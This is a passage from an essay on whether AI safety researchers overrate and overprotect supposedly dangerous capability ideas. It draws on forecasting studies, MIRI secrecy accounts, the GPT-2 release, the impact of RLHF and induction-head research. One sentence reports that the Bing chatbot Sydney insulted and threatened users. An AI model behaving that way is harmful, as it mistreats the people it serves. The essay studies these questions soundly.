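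Creators can also ignore good advice. *Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit*, by Astebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza, surveyed independent inventors whom experts had advised to stop. The advice strongly predicted failure, yet 29% kept spending money and 51% kept spending time. After the advice, optimists spent 166% more than pessimists, and inventors who had already spent $10,000 typically spent another $10,000. Inventors were more overconfident than the general population, but overconfidence in their judgement didn't explain who persisted. *Why Do Inventors Continue When Experts Say Stop?*, a related thesis on inventors who sought advice from a Canadian agency, found that the longer people had worked on an invention, the more they discounted the experts' advice.

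Persistence can be reasonable because the rewards are so uneven. *The Return to Independent Invention* followed 1,091 inventions, of which only 75 reached the market. Most of those 75 lost money, but six returned more than 1,400%, and someone who had invested in all the inventions would have earned 11.4% a year. An inventor, or a researcher who thinks she has found the next Transformer, can therefore be wrong about her own chances but right that a few such ideas bring very large returns.

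Bansal and colleagues tested whether language models favour ideas they wrote themselves and found no sign that they do. Familiarity with an idea may therefore bias judgments less than having something at stake.

### The hidden frontier

A researcher who could perfectly predict whether her idea works would still have to find out whether it is new. This is hard even for people who read widely, because most ideas combine things that already exist. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model search the literature for the components of every final solution their human experts submitted. It classed 20% as known recipes with adjusted settings, 72% as new combinations of published components and 8% as making a real change to a component. It found no solution with a wholly new component. The experts were trying to get a good score in 40 hours of computing time, not to be original, so this doesn't show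 what they could invent. But several of them had recently worked at leading AI companies, and they naturally approached a hard problem by recombining what others had published.

A literature search can't cover the methods that AI companies keep private. These may be well ahead of published methods, but a researcher outside the companies will tend to assume that an idea that is new to the literature is just as new to them. If she finds her idea in an old paper, she learns that she overrated its novelty, but if three companies have been using it privately for a year, she never finds out and keeps counting it as original.

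Greater secrecy makes an empty search less informative. Let $k$ be the chance that some company already has the trick, and $s$ the chance that a company which has it would have published it. If the researcher would have found any publication and finds none, then

$$P(\text{already known} \mid \text{no publication}) = \frac{k(1-s)}{k(1-s) + (1-k)}$$

If $k$ is one half and companies publish 80% of what they find, finding nothing in her search lowers the chance that one of them has the trick from 50% to 17%. If they publish only 20%, the chance falls to 44%, so she learns very little.

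Companies' private recipes also make it harder to predict whether an idea will help. Wang and colleagues give an example involving Muon, the optimiser that Kimi K2's developers adapted. A simple statistical predictor forecast that a further Muon variant would improve a small system called Nanochat, because most of its records of similar changes to other systems showed improvements. But Nanochat's standard recipe already used Muon, and the variant made it worse. A language model given the recipe predicted the result almost exactly. Similarly, the interpretability researcher's trick could halve the cost of training with the public recipe but do nothing for a company whose private recipe already avoids the wasted adjustments she noticed.

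She can judge the novelty of her interpretability work more reliably. A safety researcher usually keeps up with her own subfield, where she is closer to the frontier and more of the work is public. She may still be unaware of some unpublished work, though. Tan (2026), in *Notes*, suspects that companies hold alignment research they can't publish because it reveals too much about how they train their models. He offers this as an opinion, without measurements.

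An idea can still do harm after one company has it. Companies keep their methods secret from rivals as well as from outsiders, so an idea that one developer uses privately may still be new to five others. To judge the novelty condition, the researcher needs to know how many of the organisations that could use the idea already have it, and she can't find that out by reading.

### From success to danger

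No one in these studies was asked to judge whether an idea was dangerous. The NLP experts picked the better method, the circus professionals predicted an audience's reaction, and the inventors decided whether to keep going. The results are most relevant to the first of the five conditions for harm, that the idea is correct, because judging this similarly requires someone to predict an experiment's result from a plausible description. Without evidence to the contrary, the interpretability researcher can reasonably assume that her own forecast and those of a few colleagues without relevant track records are not much better than chance.

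It is less clear how the tendency to overrate one's own work applies to safety researchers. The circus creators and inventors hoped to succeed, whereas a safety researcher may be both proud of a clever idea and afraid of it, and either feeling could lead her to exaggerate its importance. If she badly wants to publish, she may instead overrate the chance that it works and underrate the harm it would do. The studies support discounting her confidence that the idea will work, but they don't show whether she will overestimate or underestimate its consequences.

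Average accuracy is also a poor measure of whether safety researchers can recognise a rare and important idea. If one idea in 20 works, a judge who always predicts failure is right 95% of the time but misses every dangerous idea. Berg's managers made a milder version of this mistake when they passed over the most unusual successes. To measure this skill, an experimenter would need a large collection of untested ideas, including a few rare and important ones, and would have to pay to test them all.

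Researchers must predict what other people will do to judge the last two conditions, which concern who would act on the idea and how soon others would find it. Machine learning experts have no obvious advantage at predicting this, and the experiments on forecasting research results didn't test that ability.

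## What does keeping an idea secret do to the judgement of it?

Suppose the interpretability researcher gives her training trick a 30% chance of working, decides that this is too dangerous, and tells nobody. A year later she still gives it 30%, which is reasonable because she has learned nothing that should change her mind. But by then she may have had a dozen similar ideas and kept those secret too. If she has come to think of herself as someone who often has dangerous ideas, her only evidence is her own guesses.

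Beren argues that secrecy shields people from everything that could prove them wrong, and that their colleagues admire them anyway for claiming to have a dangerous idea. He thinks this happens a lot in AI safety. He was fairly convinced of the need for secrecy when he entered the field, but turned against it after watching how it worked in practice. He still thinks that someone who finds a completely new technique that speeds up training a hundredfold should generally not share it, but he wants strong experimental evidence before anyone calls an ordinary idea dangerous.

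### What the holder of a secret stops learning

Researchers who keep an idea secret lose other people's criticism. In Beren's experience, they usually also skip searching the literature and running an experiment, though they could do both without revealing the idea.

It can be rational for a researcher to skip the search if she has already decided not to pursue the idea, because a thorough search is gruelling and the result won't change what she does next. But she still counts the idea as her own discovery. After a few such ideas, she concludes that dangerous ideas are easy to come by, and the next one seems more plausible than it should.

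People also skip experiments because they are fiddly and slow, and because many alignment researchers have neither the means nor the desire to run them. Beren adds that people in the field often look down on the capabilities work that a test would require. A community that opposes spreading ideas that might be dangerous can therefore end up disapproving of the experiments that would show most of those ideas to be harmless.

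Experiments and criticism help her check different conditions for harm. Judging by the NLP experts' guesses, she won't learn much from her colleagues' opinions about whether an idea works, and Beren himself says that it is often hard to tell without a test. She would learn more from a small private experiment. She needs other people mainly to judge whether the idea is new. A well-read colleague might tell her in half a minute that somebody tried her trick in 2019, but on her own she could find that out only by doing the search she skipped.

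Beren reports many cases in which people told him they had an extremely dangerous idea and, when they eventually explained it, he recognised something that had been in the public literature for several years. The published results were mixed, so few people used the idea and its latest inventor had never heard of it. He gives no count of these cases. His sample may also be skewed, because people are most likely to confide the ideas they have stopped worrying about, and the ones they still keep secret could be better.

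### Twenty untested ideas

The error from never testing ideas grows with the number of ideas. A researcher might have 20 capability ideas and give each a 30% chance of working, when the true rate for ideas like hers is 2%. (Both percentages are made up.) She would believe she is withholding about six ideas that would speed up AI, but the expected number is 0.4.

If she tested all 20, and each worked or failed independently of the others, the chance of seeing no more than one success would be

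$$P(\text{at most one success}) = (1-p)^{20} + 20\,p\,(1-p)^{19}$$

where $p$ is the rate at which her ideas work. This comes to 0.8% if $p$ is 0.3 and 94% if $p$ is 0.02. So she would very probably see one success or none, and she would have to admit that this hardly ever happens to someone whose ideas work 30% of the time.

She wouldn't need to test all of them to start having doubts. Suppose she starts out 95% confident in the 30% figure and thinks there is a 5% chance that the rate is only 2%. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, her confidence in the 30% figure falls to about 40% after ten failures in a row and to about 2% after 20. If she tests nothing, her confidence stays at 95% however many ideas she has.

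Real experiments are messier than this. If her tests were as fallible as the one in Kohavi's worked example, she would expect five or six positive results if 30% of her ideas worked, and about one if 2% did. She could still tell these cases apart, although the single positive result would probably be a false alarm. Her ideas may also share an assumption, such as a mistaken belief about which adjustments to the weights are wasted, and then 20 failures would be much weaker evidence than 20 independent ones. She also can't learn from small tests how her ideas would perform at large scale or whether they are new.

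If a researcher publishes only the ideas she considers harmless, readers will correct her judgement of those but not of the alarming ones. Similarly, a bank that turns down every applicant below a certain credit score never learns how many would have repaid unless it lends to a few of them anyway. The equivalent for the researcher is to test a few of her most alarming ideas in private.

### Whether people err towards secrecy

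One reader who liked Beren's essay agreed that feedback is poor, and that people can therefore be very bad at recognising dangerous information for a long time without noticing. But this is equally true of people who share too freely. In his view, Beren's claim that alignment researchers keep too much secret is plausible but needs its own evidence, because poor feedback doesn't show which way people err.

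A researcher who checks the ideas she withheld will probably find that they were less powerful than she thought, even if she has no general bias towards alarm. Suppose her estimates are right on average, but too high for some ideas and too low for others. If she withholds the ideas she rates highest, these will include more than their share of the ones she overrated. The winner of an auction tends to overpay for the same reason.

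She is more likely to discover that she underrated an idea than that she overrated one, since she shares the ideas she underrates and somebody may respond. That chance is still smaller than it looks, because a company that adopts an idea from a forum post has no reason to announce it. She could publish several useful capability ideas, hear nothing, and conclude that her posts are harmless. The auction effect therefore gives some support to Beren's view that people overrate the secrets they keep. Whether they keep too many also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

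Feedback is scarce in AI safety for reasons besides secrecy. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field that has largely replaced traditional peer review, which is too slow for it, with its own channels for sharing knowledge. Some people don't write papers at all, and Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, explains in the article that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may feel there is no time. Such a researcher gets little outside criticism even if she keeps nothing secret, so if her judgement is poor, secrecy may not be the cause.

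### Admiration for secrets

Beren's other argument is about reputation. Someone who says she has an idea too dangerous to share is claiming to be both clever and responsible, and her colleagues can't check whether the idea is any good. He compares the secret idea to a share that nobody can sell short. Short sellers borrow shares they think are overpriced, sell them, and buy them back after the price falls, which helps to bring inflated prices down. A secret idea isn't subject to a similar correction, so people go on overvaluing it.

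Researchers who hint that they have a secret idea that would speed up AI can be wrong without lying. Suppose one researcher in 50 correctly believes they have such an idea, and one in five of the others sincerely but wrongly believes the same. If everyone who believes this hints at it, about 11 of the 50 will be hinting, and only one will be right. Listeners who can't see the ideas can't tell which one.

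Beren also compares safety researchers who keep capability ideas secret to socialist intellectuals at a party who all claim to have thought of a billion-dollar company but to be too principled to found it. He calls the analogy highly uncharitable, and some of the intellectuals may be right. He grants that thinking hard about the dangers of AI might give people unusual insight into what makes it powerful, much as studying exploitation might teach someone how to get rich, but he sees no strong evidence that it has.

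Beren says that access to secrets becomes a mark of rank in organisations. Senior people see more of the secret material and usually decide what counts as dangerous. They can also defend a decision by saying that the reasons for it are too dangerous to share, so nobody else can challenge those reasons. Beren mostly assumes good faith, but he warns that a cynical manager could use the same excuse to stop employees from sharing what they know about bad behaviour. These are one person's observations, and he names no organisation.

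The argument about reputation only applies to researchers who let others know they have a secret idea. A researcher who never mentions her idea gets no admiration for it, yet she loses at least as much feedback as one who hints at hers. Beren also goes too far when he says that overclaiming has no downside. A researcher who withholds her work has fewer papers to show an employer or funder, and someone else may get the credit for the same idea.

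Researchers may also keep quiet for reasons that have little to do with vanity, such as convenience or fear of blame. In an online discussion of secrecy at MIRI, one participant had the impression that many researchers there could have said more without breaking any rule, but stayed silent because it was simpler than keeping track of the limits. *Occupational Infohazards*, an essay by the former MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor, mentions a friend who visited MIRI briefly and decided that its main concern was to avoid being the one responsible for a dangerous AI. A researcher who stays silent for either reason still doesn't find out whether her idea was any good.

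Funders have the same difficulty as colleagues. When MIRI explained its nondisclosure policy in 2018, it told readers that if its published theories hadn't excited them, its new research probably wouldn't either. That was candid, but it meant that supporters had to judge the secret research by its resemblance to the published work. Another participant in the online discussions thought that if funders insist on seeing secret ideas, the ideas spread, but if they don't, researchers can exaggerate their insights without ever having to account for it.

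### Experiments on secret information

Beren's argument about reputation assumes that people overvalue secret knowledge. Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014), in *The Secrecy Heuristic*, tested something close to this in three experiments about American foreign policy. In one, people making recommendations about foreign political candidates gave more weight to secret information than to public information. In another, people read documents supposedly from the State Department and the National Security Council, and rated the information more highly when the documents were secret. The last experiment found the same preference with a National Security Council document, and participants also thought better of other people's decisions when the information behind them was secret.

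*Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, the experimenters' article in The New York Times, reports that labeling information secret made people consider it more accurate and reliable, even though it was otherwise identical. One experiment used government policy papers from 1995.

Giving extra weight to secret information is a fairly sensible mistake in foreign policy. Spies and diplomats do sometimes know things that newspapers don't, and people who can't check a claim about a foreign candidate have to go by something. A secrecy label on a government document is at least a sign that an official decided it was worth protecting. A capability idea may have had no such check, because the person who calls it dangerous is often the person who thought of it. If people trust the inventor's label as much as an official one, they will be more wrong about AI than they were about foreign policy.

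The part of the last experiment about other people's decisions is the closest to AI safety, where colleagues usually hear that an idea exists without seeing it. It suggests that a researcher who says "I have private reasons for this" may get more credit than she would for giving the same reasons aloud. However, the participants were judging foreign policy decisions, and machine-learning researchers may be harder to impress. They know how often ideas fail, and some openly scorn people who claim secret insights into AI.

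The effect of forbidden information may also vary with the audience. *Forbidden knowledge claims polarize beliefs and critical thinking across political lines* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) reports on research by Victoria Parker and colleagues into claims that information on controversial subjects such as COVID-19 had been censored. People's responses to these claims depended on their political ideology. Censorship differs from official secrecy, so this research neither confirms nor contradicts the earlier experiments, but it is a reason not to assume that everyone reacts to a secret in the same way.

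All of this concerns people who hear about someone else's secret, but psychologists have also studied people who keep secrets. *The Experience of Secrecy* reports ten studies in which people found their minds wandering to their secrets far more often than they had to hide them from anyone. The studies examined well-being, not whether people came to overrate what they were hiding. It is only a guess that an idea seems more important each time its inventor returns to it.

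### Thomas Kwa's year at MIRI

*Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) gives the most detailed account of what secrecy does to a research team. It is a public dialogue in which two forum members question Thomas Kwa about his time at MIRI from September 2022 to September 2023. Kwa worked in a small team of junior researchers under Nate Soares, one of MIRI's leaders, who spent about one week in six with them. The team was trying to understand how an idealised goal-seeking mind would think. They produced little, and Kwa said he was "pretty underwhelmed" with the result.

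Soares wouldn't tell the team most of his detailed ideas about the subject because he considered them close to capability insights. As Kwa understood the reasoning, sharing them had some benefits, but good researchers could do without the ideas, and the team's chance of success was too low to justify the risk. The ideas Soares did share had to stay inside the team unless he approved their release. Team members could decide for themselves whether to share their own ideas.

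In practice they couldn't separate their own ideas from Soares's. The project's purpose was to absorb his way of thinking, so almost all their ideas owed something to him. Before telling an outsider about an idea, they would have needed a long conversation about which earlier ideas it came from. Kwa says that this strongly discouraged them from sharing anything, even though the rule covered only Soares's ideas.

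The theory behind the caution was that Soares and Yudkowsky think in a way that is useful for both alignment and capabilities. If the team talked to other alignment researchers, this way of thinking would spread through the field and reach OpenAI, where it would speed up AI development. Kwa came to believe that the team had too little evidence for this. The lack of impressive results after a year also suggested to him that the ideas were probably not very dangerous, and he worried much less about discussing most of them.

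That inference is weaker than it sounds because the team was working without most of Soares's ideas. Its failure is some evidence of what the team could do, but little evidence of whether the withheld ideas were powerful. Kwa thought full access would likely have made the project more successful, though he wasn't certain.

Kwa's best evidence that secrecy did harm is a conversation the team had with an outside researcher near the end of the project. The researcher pointed out so many problems that Kwa says he would have left earlier if he had heard them earlier. The main problem was that the team's ideas weren't different enough from those of other computer scientists for there to be many easy discoveries left. This mistake about novelty closely fits Beren's description. Half a dozen people had been able to talk freely with one another for months, but they had all been learning the same way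 of thinking, and an outsider had to tell them it was less unusual than they thought.

The team also neglected some of the literature. Kwa wished they had engaged more with the modern descendants of symbolic AI, an older approach that represents knowledge as explicit rules. His teammate Jeremy Gillen agreed that they had sometimes looked too little at past work, but he had also lost time on irrelevant papers. Neither blamed secrecy for this, and inexperienced researchers make the same mistake on public projects.

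Kwa also blamed the project's failure on the team's inexperience, the lack of concrete problems to solve, Soares's unusual methods and the difficulty of communicating with him. His teammates saw the year differently. Gillen found the secrecy rules basically reasonable and said he had learned more in six months than at any other time in his life, although he agreed that the project had failed to solve any part of alignment. Peter Barnett described his view as between Kwa's and Gillen's. Vivek Hebbar was still excited about a direction he said he wouldn't have found without Soares.

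Soares replied after skimming part of the dialogue. He said he hadn't sought to be a mentor. Hebbar had proposed it, and Soares was happy to offer money but reluctant to give much time, so they settled on occasional attention, which both regretted. He thought this explained much of what looked like bad management. He didn't address the complaint about secrecy. In the account by Bird Concept and colleagues, then, nobody disputes that the rules existed, but the claim about how they affected the research is Kwa's opinion, which at least one teammate didn't share.

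Kwa thought that a breakthrough was unlikely to arrive all at once, so the team could have worked openly and gone private once its results became impressive. Defenders of secrecy reply that by the time a group knows it has a dangerous secret, it may be too late or too risky to start making rules about it, and that flaws in a policy are easier to fix before anything depends on it. Which view is right depends on how suddenly dangerous ideas appear. Kwa's plan gives researchers time to stop talking if such ideas usually need months of visible improvement, but they would have to be careful from the start if one sentence is enough to give an idea away.

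### Jessica Taylor's account and its critics

Taylor's essay describes MIRI around 2017, before the organisation announced its nondisclosure policy. Much of the essay concerns other things, and several people involved dispute her version of events. Her account of secrecy is still relevant because it describes what it is like to hear that dangerous knowledge exists without being able to examine it.

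By Taylor's account, Soares told her that the pieces needed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's, were probably already available and that someone only had to put them together. He didn't explain how, on the grounds that this would be dangerous, but he encouraged her to work it out and said she could. Taylor had studied machine learning for her master's degree at Stanford, and she considered the task far beyond her. She came to believe that people at MIRI gained authority by seeming to have dangerous knowledge and used this impression to dismiss those who disagreed.

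Soares remembers it differently. According to a note Taylor added to the essay, he said he hadn't meant that the pieces probably already existed, and he hadn't expected either of them to produce a workable design. Taylor maintains that her interpretation was reasonable given what he said. If Soares is right, she heard a confident claim when he meant a much more tentative one. Even then, secrecy probably made the misunderstanding harder to clear up, because he wasn't going to give the reasons that would have shown how sure he was.

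Soares and Taylor disagree more broadly about how far her summaries can be trusted. Replying to an earlier essay of hers, Soares wrote that she was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them, but that he felt misunderstood, and that the two had regularly miscommunicated near the end of her time at MIRI. In *Experimental Two-Axis Voting*, the comment thread on the later essay, he called many of her claims "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted". Another commenter there thought that any summary she gave of someone else's words was more likely than not to misrepresent them. Taylor replied to Soares that nobody's memory is perfect, and that she could have asked more clarifying questions at the time but had found it too stressful.

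She also says that MIRI told its researchers not to discuss their work with one another, because some had secret projects and would have had to reveal that if a colleague asked. Researchers were supposed to go to Soares instead, and he would put people with similar projects in touch. Some readers found the policy absurd when she first described it. They argued that people who understand the dangers of AI need to be able to talk to each other to stay ahead of those who don't.

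Others thought the policy sounded normal, because military and intelligence organisations routinely tell people only what their own work requires, even within small groups. Some of their employees can't admit that their projects exist. Everyone, however trustworthy, has some small chance of letting a secret slip, and the rule limits how much any one person can reveal. Taylor answered that this didn't explain the policy she remembered, which hid only who had a secret project. An outsider could learn almost nothing about AI from that. A researcher who said "I'm on a secret project" and nothing else would have protected the ideas just as well, and colleagues could have carried on talking.

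Taylor's most important argument in *Occupational Infohazards* is that the information people needed to judge whether the secrecy was justified was itself secret. This argument doesn't depend on anyone's memory. An employee or donor who wondered whether MIRI's ideas were dangerous would have had to see them, and would have been told they were too dangerous to show. Taylor thinks later events vindicated her doubts. She cites a post in which MIRI reported limited progress during 2020 in the research directions it had started in 2017, the ones its leaders had been most excited about. The post is good evidence that the research hadn't gone well, but it doesn't show that secrecy was a mistake in 2017, because nobody knew then how the research would turn out, and MIRI had said only that its ideas might be relevant to capabilities.

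Outsiders can criticise a secrecy policy even if they can't criticise the ideas it covers. Conjecture published its policy, admitted that it was imperfect and asked for comments. But the policy treats it as certain that some employees will work on dangerous projects. Readers could tell Conjecture whether its rules were clear or easy to follow, but not whether the projects were dangerous enough to need them.

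Taylor thinks people can show that they have secret knowledge without revealing it. In the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, mathematicians kept their best methods to themselves and used them to win public contests. A rival could see that a method worked without learning what it was. Taylor says Soares and others at MIRI never used their supposed knowledge to win a bet or an argument in this way. The interpretability researcher could do something similar by training a model to an agreed standard with half the usual computation, but everyone watching would learn that such a trick exists.

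## How have past judgements of danger turned out?

Outsiders cannot check most judgements that an AI idea is dangerous, because the people who make them keep them private. The exceptions are cases where somebody announced a worry in public, or where work meant for safety turned out to be useful to people building more powerful AI. Three such cases are documented well enough to compare what people believed with what happened: a student's copy of a language model, a training method that ended up in commercial chatbots, and interpretability research that helped two teams design new kinds of network.

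### A student's copy of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights that could write several coherent paragraphs. The company released a paper and a much smaller version of the model, but held back the full model for fear that people would use it for purposes such as spam and fake news. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

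Connor Leahy, a computer science undergraduate in Munich, built his own copy of GPT-2. He had taught himself machine learning and had never worked with a Transformer before. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (Leahy, 2019), he estimated that the project took about 200 hours of work and €600–800, plus a great deal of free computing time from Google. He announced on 6 June that he would release the model on 1 July unless someone showed him a convincing reason not to.

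A week later, Leahy decided against release. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a forum post named after his announcement, quotes his explanation at length. He had talked for an hour with three people from OpenAI, who told him more about the possible dangers, but he "still wasn't really convinced to not release". Buck Shlegeris of MIRI then persuaded him with an argument that had little to do with GPT-2. Shlegeris argued that someone will eventually build something truly dangerous, and that before then researchers need to be in the habit of respecting each other's safety concerns, including the mistaken ones. Leahy said he still stood by most of his original case for release.

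Leahy's copy was also much weaker than he had thought. He had assumed that similar hardware and code close to the published description would give him a similar model. In his *Addendum: Evaluation of My Model* (2019), he admitted that he had let test data mix with his training data, used measures whose mathematics he didn't understand, and published samples from a half-trained version. OpenAI helped him test the model properly. On three standard tests where lower scores are better, GPT-2 scored 18.67, 8.63 and 36.51, and his copy scored 43.79, 109.47 and 202.29. He doubted that his copy was even as dangerous as OpenAI's smallest version, which anyone could already download.

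Leahy withheld the model anyway, partly because someone might save computation by using it as a starting point, and partly because releasing it would have undermined his message. One forum reader suspected that he was also protecting his reputation, since withholding a model on principle looks better than releasing a failed one. The forum post's writer replied that if Leahy had mainly wanted approval from important people, the meeting at OpenAI should have been enough to change his mind. Whatever his motives, his opinion of the danger had shifted only a little, so the case is a weak test of whether he could judge danger. It better illustrates how wrong an untested belief about one's own work can be.

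OpenAI's judgement is easier to check. While the company was still releasing larger versions of GPT-2 in stages, two master's students with no experience of language modelling published their own copy of the full model. They argued in *OpenGPT-2* that delaying release depends on the model being hard to reproduce, and that GPT-2 wasn't. OpenAI released the original nine months after first announcing it. Its *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", while acknowledging that the company couldn't know about every threat. OpenAI's partners had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. But in a survey, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest version, so holding back the full model once that version was out probably made little difference.

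In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini (2025) recalls representing Google at a dinner where OpenAI discussed GPT-2 with other researchers. He had planned to argue that OpenAI was being too cautious. He now thinks he was right about GPT-2, which by his account harmed nobody, but "right for the wrong reasons". In his view, the model was too incompetent to do damage, and the people who worried about its successors had the better argument. Jack Clark, who was at OpenAI at the time, similarly concludes in an essay quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) that it is possible to be right about what will happen and still have little chance of getting the timing right. By 2024, according to Willison, anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20.

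The warning about GPT-2 looks like a false alarm about that model in 2019, but much less like one about where such models were heading. OpenAI feared that people would misuse a finished model, whereas the interpretability researcher fears speeding up the whole field. The paper that described GPT-2 was public from the start, so anyone who wanted to build something bigger already had the idea.

A quiet period after a release is good evidence about whether the model causes sudden catastrophe, but poor evidence about whether the release sped up AI development. *Why Release a Large Language Model* explains why the open-source group EleutherAI thought it safe to publish models as large as GPT-3. GPT-3 already existed and no malicious AI had taken over, so the group was confident that such models were not "world-endingly dangerous". But the following year would have looked just as uneventful if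 a release had brought powerful AI forward by a month.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's opinions of its output. In the usual version, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers then train the first model to produce answers the second rates highly. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, wrote about the approach in 2015 and worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020.

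Christiano never expected RLHF to solve alignment by itself. He thought it would run into trouble once people could no longer judge a model's actions, and he wanted researchers to start on that problem. Most of those he talked to were uninterested because they believed that collecting enough human judgements for even basic RLHF would be impractical. He wanted to get the basic version working so that people would move on to the harder ones. But in late 2022 OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which became an enormous success, and some people in AI safety began to blame the method for the rush of investment that followed.

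RLHF clearly met four of the five conditions for harm. It worked, it worked on large models, it was new, and a company used it. The dispute is about how much later AI companies would have got to the same place without it. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, argued that the difference was small, because companies could have trained models to imitate good answers, which works nearly as well, and because somebody was increasingly certain to try RLHF as models improved. In a footnote he added later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over four years. Three tenths of a percent of that period is a little over four days, which agrees with his own estimate of "a few days".

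He also questioned whether such a delay would have been worthwhile. He thinks that without RLHF, people would have underestimated language models for longer and then caught up more abruptly, and that most useful safety research will happen when researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous. He compared holding back RLHF to lobbying against improvements to the tax code in the hope that more painful taxes will turn the public against taxation.

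Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He estimated that ChatGPT had advanced capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have. He credited RLHF with most of that, because he thought it was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3. He also didn't think other companies had been about to do the same. The only other leading developer with a working RLHF system was Anthropic, many of whose staff had come from OpenAI.

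Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved a lot since GPT-3, that OpenAI had turned it into a conversational assistant anyone could use, and that people were surprised because they hadn't been following the field. He thought the reception would have been similar if OpenAI had trained the model only on examples of good conversations. He also thought John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have done this or something equally good anyway. Habryka didn't find that example convincing, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have held back if someone had argued the point with him.

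Habryka and Christiano resolved part of their disagreement by comparing what they counted as AI investment. Habryka's total for 2023 was $200–500 billion, far more than Christiano had assumed. Christiano readily accepted that ChatGPT had raised investment by $10 billion, which is only 2–5% of that total. He guessed that if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT, powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka guessed eight to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money was aimed more directly at building AGI and because ChatGPT might have started a race between Google and Microsoft. If at least half of the effect was due to RLHF, as Habryka believed, then RLHF alone brought powerful AI at least four to eight weeks closer. Christiano's estimate for RLHF would be far smaller, since he thought a chatbot trained without it would have done about as well.

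A few weeks later, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, insulted and threatened users, and a forum commenter guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka took this as evidence that the alternatives to RLHF weren't good enough for a commercial product. Christiano had cited comparisons in which RLHF gave only a modest improvement over ordinary training. But those comparisons measured typical performance, and a company worries more about what its chatbot says to a user who is trying to provoke it. This is a good reason to side with Habryka on how useful RLHF was, though it depends on the commenter's guess being right.

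Habryka also recalled, though he said he might be misremembering, that before ChatGPT Christiano had thought such a large commercial effect unlikely, because if a lack of RLHF were holding back profitable products, more people interested in capabilities would have been working on it. If Habryka remembers correctly, Christiano's reasoning was the efficient-market argument that Beren makes about capabilities research. That argument is usually right, but RLHF may be an exception, where safety researchers reached a valuable method first because they wanted it for another reason.

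One reader thought Christiano's defence was self-defeating, because if others would have developed RLHF anyway, his work achieved nothing for safety either, and if they wouldn't have, he is responsible for the harm. But getting the method a few months earlier might help a small group of alignment researchers and hardly matter to a company that wasn't ready to build a chatbot. Christiano admitted that this head start had been worth less than he hoped. He could have waited, since most of the more advanced methods he wanted to build on RLHF didn't work well with models of GPT-3's generation. He had underestimated the size of model they needed by a factor of about 100.

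The argument resumed in May 2024 under Leake's post urging researchers to stop publishing. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that more than ten times as many people were trying to improve capabilities as to improve safety. Let $N_s$ and $N_c$ be the numbers of safety and capabilities researchers, and let $e$ be how much the average safety researcher adds to capabilities, as a fraction of what the average capabilities researcher adds. Then safety researchers speed up capabilities by

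$$\text{speed-up} = e\,\frac{N_s}{N_c}$$

Even if every safety researcher switched to capabilities work and was just as good at it ($e = 1$), the speed-up would be less than 10%. If they instead stopped publishing and this halved their pace, safety research would slow by 50%.

A critic answered that $e$ could be large and gave RLHF as an example, saying it had let OpenAI turn strange text predictors into a useful product. Greenblatt was sceptical and referred him to Christiano's essay. Another participant claimed that RLHF makes models less capable, noting that models without it can play chess very well. Both claims about RLHF could be true, because a method can reduce a model's skill somewhat and still make it much easier to sell.

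The weak point in Greenblatt's calculation is that $e$ is an average. If 99 safety researchers in 100 add nothing to capabilities and one adds 200 times as much as a typical capabilities researcher, then $e$ is 2 and the speed-up could approach 20%. Christiano's modest view of his own influence allows for such an imbalance, since he guessed he was among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI in those years, though not among the top ten. Greenblatt accepted that a few highly original contributions could overturn his conclusion, but he didn't believe safety research had produced them.

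### Induction heads and two new architectures

In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic published an interpretability study of "induction heads", small parts of a Transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current word in the text and copy whatever came after it. This lets a model that has read "Connor Leahy" once complete the name when it next sees "Connor". The team argued that induction heads account for most of a Transformer's ability to pick up patterns from the text it is given.

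*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao et al., 2022) used this finding to investigate why state space models, a competitor to the Transformer, had been worse at language. The Transformer compares every token with every other, so the computation for this step grows with the square of the text's length. State space models carry a running summary forward instead, and need little more than twice the computation for a text twice as long. The paper tested small networks on a puzzle based on induction heads. Each network read a sequence of 30 tokens in which a special marker appeared twice, and had to recall which token had followed the marker the first time. A Transformer-style network was right every time. Two existing state space models scored 35.6% and 6.8%, when guessing would have scored 5%.

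The team concluded that those models could not remember what came after a particular event or compare tokens in different places. They designed a new layer, H3, to do both. It solved the puzzle perfectly and nearly matched the Transformer on ordinary text, with a prediction error of 21.0 to the Transformer's 20.6. The two older models had scored 24.9 and 24.0.

*Hungry Hungry Hippos* credits Olsson's team with the tasks that motivated the design. It also credits earlier state space models and a less compute-intensive form of attention, which loosely inspired the layer. Interpretability research therefore provided a test of what the older models lacked, but the components of the new design came from elsewhere. Even the test may not have been essential, because a second puzzle, which the paper credits to different researchers, also exposed the older models' weakness. It did so less dramatically,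 with scores of 86% and 78% compared with 100% for attention. The new design, H3, also had almost no advantage once ordinary attention was added. With two attention layers, H3's error fell to 19.6, while one of the older models reached 19.8.

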